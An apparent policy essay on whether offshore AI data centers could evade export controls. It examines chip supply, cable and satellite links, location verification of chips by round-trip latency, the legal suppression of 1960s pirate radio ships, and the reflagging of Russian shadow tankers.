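An owner can keep an old tanker running with parts and labor from many countries, but accelerators come from very few suppliers. Those suppliers could refuse to sell replacements, repair faulty equipment or provide software updates. Installed software would probably keep working after support ended. Over a few years, however, chips would fail that the operator couldn't replace, and it might be unable to run newer programs.

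A data center connected by cable depends on the country where the cable comes ashore. Article 79 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves each coastal state free to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea, and the United States requires a license to land one. A government could use the license to forbid the cable from carrying traffic for an unapproved data center. The data center's owner would then need a landing point in a more lenient country, and perhaps a much longer cable.

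Satellite operators could find a floating data center and disconnect it, because they have to know roughly where a terminal is to direct a signal to it. But one company's refusal would matter only if its competitors refused too, because text takes up so little capacity that a modest group of satellite terminals could carry it. If 8,000 accelerators each produced 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at 4 bytes per token, the total would be 32 megabytes, or 256 megabits, a second. Training needs even less of a connection, since a finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes.

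The customers may be easier to reach than the vessel. A government can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to rent computing from an unapproved data center, wherever it is. Richardson and colleagues discuss earlier proposals to make data center operators enforce AI rules on their customers. This would work at sea with an operator that wanted to keep its suppliers and reputation, but a government would have to put pressure directly on the customers of an operator that had gone to sea to avoid the rules.

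### Proposals to verify where chips are

Chips could also help to report their own location. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. Checks from several servers narrow down the area where the chip could be.

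The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In late 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that customers could choose to install to track their chips. An operator who wanted to hide a data center would presumably not install it, so an optional tool mostly helps honest owners detect theft or diversion.

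The method also works less well at sea. The servers would normally be on land, possibly thousands of kilometers away, and a satellite link adds delay. A geostationary satellite orbits at a height of about 36,000 kilometers, so a message and its reply travel at least 144,000 kilometers in total, which takes about 0.48 seconds. The formula gives a maximum distance of 72,000 kilometers, which doesn't rule out any place on Earth. With a satellite in a low orbit and a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the limit would be 6,000 kilometers. That might show that a chip in the Atlantic wasn't in China, but it couldn't distinguish a ship from a building on the coast. A satellite operator that shared its data could give a better estimate of the chip's location.

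Verifying the location of chips would be most useful if someone had bought them for a building in Malaysia and secretly moved them to a ship. It would be less useful if the chips were on a ship at the location given in the export license. US rules also restrict who may rent some chips, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

### The radio ships of the 1960s

The closest precedent for a data center at sea is a group of radio stations that broadcast to Europe from ships and platforms outside territorial waters. Governments shut most of them down by punishing the people on land who supplied and paid them, without seizing the ships.

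Offshore radio stations met a demand that national broadcasters had neglected. In 1965, radio was a state monopoly without advertising in thirteen European countries (Guilfoyle, 2009, *Unauthorised broadcasting on the high seas*). The BBC played little pop music, partly because its agreements with the record industry limited how many hours of recordings it could play. Radio Caroline began broadcasting from a ship off the English coast in March 1964, according to The National Archives (2017), and covered its costs by selling advertising. A survey that Caroline commissioned in 1966 put the audiences of Caroline and its rival Radio London at more than 8 million.

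Pirate radio ships posed much the same legal problem as a data center ship would. Robertson (1982), in *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, explains that an international regulation of 1959 prohibited broadcasting from ships and aircraft outside national territory but left enforcement to individual states, which on the high seas meant the flag state. One of Radio Caroline's two ships was reportedly registered in Panama, and a scholar at the time suspected that both had a second flag ready for emergencies.

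The regulation didn't mention platforms fixed to the seabed, and a Dutch company built one just outside Dutch territorial waters to broadcast radio and television. In 1964 the Netherlands passed a law claiming authority over such platforms. The government argued that the open sea shouldn't be without law and that the nearest coastal state was the natural one to apply it. Dutch officers then landed on the platform and shut down the transmitter. No other government protested, probably because the platform had no foreign flag or owner.

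Governments tried to stop radio ships by targeting people and companies on shore. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden passed similar laws in August 1962 that also penalized financial and technical support, according to Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament. Each country treated the others' citizens as its own, so a Swede couldn't escape prosecution by working from Denmark. One station, Radio Syd, still repeatedly resumed broadcasting after its director was fined and sentenced to prison.

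The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) spread this approach to more countries. Its members agreed to punish anyone who ran an offshore station or knowingly helped one, including by providing or repairing equipment, bringing supplies, transporting people, producing programs, or ordering or arranging advertisements. Each country was to apply these rules to everyone on its territory and ships, and to its own citizens on any ship outside national territory. The agreement gave no country a new right to board foreign ships.

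Britain put the same idea into the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which took effect at midnight on August 14 of that year. The act barred British citizens from operating a broadcasting station on a foreign ship on the high seas. It also made it an offense for people in Britain to supply the ship with food or fuel, ferry people to it, repair its transmitter or hire its crew, if they had reasonable cause to believe the ship was used for broadcasting. Even supplying records or publishing the program times was a crime. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. The act made exceptions for rescue and medical help.

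The Act was especially strict about advertising. It treated an advertisement as placed wherever people received the broadcast, so a company couldn't avoid the law by signing the contract abroad. If a broadcast suggested that a company had sponsored it, the company had to prove that it hadn't. Post Office officials listened and noted the exact time of each advertisement on Radio Caroline. The station mixed in fake advertisements to make the real sponsors harder to prosecute.

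### How far the stations fell silent

Ten stations were broadcasting around Britain at the peak in 1966, according to Pirate Radio Hall of Fame's *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven*, an enthusiasts' history. Only Caroline's two ships remained after the Act took effect. Radio London closed nine hours before the deadline because it couldn't find enough foreign advertisers, or British ones willing to break the law. Radio 355 had closed a week earlier, when its contract with the Dutch company that crewed and serviced its ship was about to expire.

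The Act did not cause every closure. Britain had redrawn the baselines of its territorial sea in 1964, which brought some old wartime forts inside it. Radio City, which used one of these forts, closed in February 1967 after a court convicted its operator of broadcasting from territorial waters. Radio 390, on another fort, closed in July after losing a court case.

Caroline moved its offices to Amsterdam and supplied its ships from the Netherlands. Both ships kept broadcasting until March 1968, when money problems forced them off the air, and they were later impounded in Amsterdam. The BBC had launched a legal alternative, the pop station Radio 1, in September 1967. That was too late to explain the closures in August, but Radio 1 may have made Caroline harder to sustain.

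The campaign's main gap was the Netherlands, which didn't outlaw support for radio ships until 1974. Four ships, including a revived Caroline, were operating from there at the time, according to Pirate Radio Hall of Fame's *August 1974*. One belonged to a Belgian who did business through the Netherlands because Belgium had already banned such stations. Caroline survived the Dutch law too and later broadcast from another ship, the *Ross Revenge*, according to Ship Technology's *Pirate radio*.

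Article 109 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which grew out of a 1974 proposal by nine European countries, gave governments a much stronger power after most of the stations had gone. A station's operators can be tried in the flag state, in their home country, or in any country that receives the broadcast or suffers interference from it. Any of those countries may also board the ship, arrest the people on board and seize the equipment.

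Robertson called Article 109 "an exercise in overkill" because laws against supplying pirate stations or advertising on them had already worked. That verdict now looks a little too confident, since it came before Radio Caroline's return. *Sinking the radio pirates* (2011) describes how, between 1964 and 1991, British governments moved from controlling activities on land to trying to control the high seas. The later approach was awkward for a country that had long defended the freedom of the seas.

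### Why customers for computing are harder to reach

A government could copy the British Act and make it a crime to supply, repair, crew or rent from an unlicensed data center at sea. It would need to pass the law before such a vessel appeared. The United States had no such law when radio ships became a problem there. Bender argued in *The Case of The SARAH* that the country had no jurisdiction to stop its own citizens from broadcasting on foreign-registered ships, and recommended parts of the British Act as a model.

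The radio laws worked because the countries that objected to the stations also governed the market their advertisers sold to. An advertiser on Radio London wanted to sell to people in Britain, so it usually had a business there that British police could reach. A data center's customers can be anywhere. If the United States objected to a ship that rented accelerators to a Chinese company, the customer would answer mainly to the Chinese government, which might approve of the rental.

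Anyone with a receiver could also hear who was paying a radio station, while a data center can encrypt its traffic and keep its customer list secret. A station had to stay near its audience, where the few ports within reach could agree to cut off its supplies. A data center connected by satellite could operate much farther away, where more countries might be willing to supply it.

Article 109 wouldn't cover a private link between a computer and a customer, because it applies only to sound and television broadcasts meant for the general public. Governments would have to negotiate a new exception to the flag state's authority, and countries that wanted the computing would have little reason to agree.

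A data center is more vulnerable than a radio ship in one respect. Radio stations could get transmitters from many suppliers, whereas a government that controls the supply of advanced accelerators can act before the vessel sails. But legal competition is harder to arrange. Robertson thought conventional stations could have driven the pirates out of business within weeks by playing the same music. If a data center's customers went to sea because export controls kept them from renting elsewhere, offering them a legal alternative would mean giving up the controls.

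### When a state takes over the protection

Unlike the radio stations, many shadow tankers have a government willing to protect them, and pressure on the fleet has led some of them to take its flag. *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia* (Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that 148 of the shadow tankers active in 2026 were sailing under Russia's flag by the end of May. They carried more than a fifth of the fleet's oil, or about 800,000 barrels a day. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) put the Russian flag's share at 3 percent in May 2025 and 23 percent a year later.

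Most of these ships had joined the register recently. In a narrower count, KSE Institute found 82 Russian-flagged tankers exporting oil in the first quarter of 2026, and only 17 of them had flown that flag since before 2022. Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock think diplomatic pressure on registries and the boarding of stateless ships left Russia little choice but to use its own flag.

The harshest measure, a US listing, seems to have done the most to drive ships to Russia's flag. Katinas and colleagues found a much larger shift to that flag after US listings than after EU ones. Some of the US-listed ships belonged to Russia's state shipping company, though, so they might have moved anyway.

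The EU bars any ship flying the Russian flag from its ports, even if the ship is not individually listed. The ban also covers ships that left the Russian register after the invasion of Ukraine. It has little effect on a tanker that never visits Europe, and it would have even less on a data center that stayed at sea.

Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock argue that if Russia neglects its duties as a flag state, other countries could take it to arbitration or respond with proportionate countermeasures. Past arbitration has had modest results. After Russia seized a Greenpeace ship during the *Prirazlomnaya* protest, arbitrators awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million, but Russia rejected the tribunal's authority and eventually paid €2.7 million in a settlement. A case over a data center would be harder, because a flag state has no clear duty to supervise a ship's computing.

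Russia needs its tankers because most of its oil has to cross the sea, but the sponsor of a data center at sea could usually move the accelerators to a building at home. Enough pressure on the vessel would therefore probably lead the sponsor to move them ashore, where bans on insuring the vessel or letting it into port would have no effect. Controls on chips would still apply, and foreign governments would at least know which state was responsible.

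It is important to find out early who is behind a vessel, because a private operator is more vulnerable to sanctions than a state-backed one. A private operator needs customers who pay on time and a crew that can travel, and it has to cover its own losses. Putting the company on a sanctions list and punishing its suppliers could ruin it fairly quickly, much as the loss of advertisers ruined Radio London. If a state backs the operator, the main remaining measure is to restrict its supply of accelerators, which would have little effect if the state makes its own.

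Many cases would fall between a private business and a state operation, as the shadow fleet does, in which private shell companies own the ships and Russian insurers cover them. The owner's response to losing a flag would be a useful clue to who was behind the data center. A private owner would probably look for another lenient registry. If a powerful state offered its own flag instead, officials would have good reason to suspect that they were no longer dealing with a private business.
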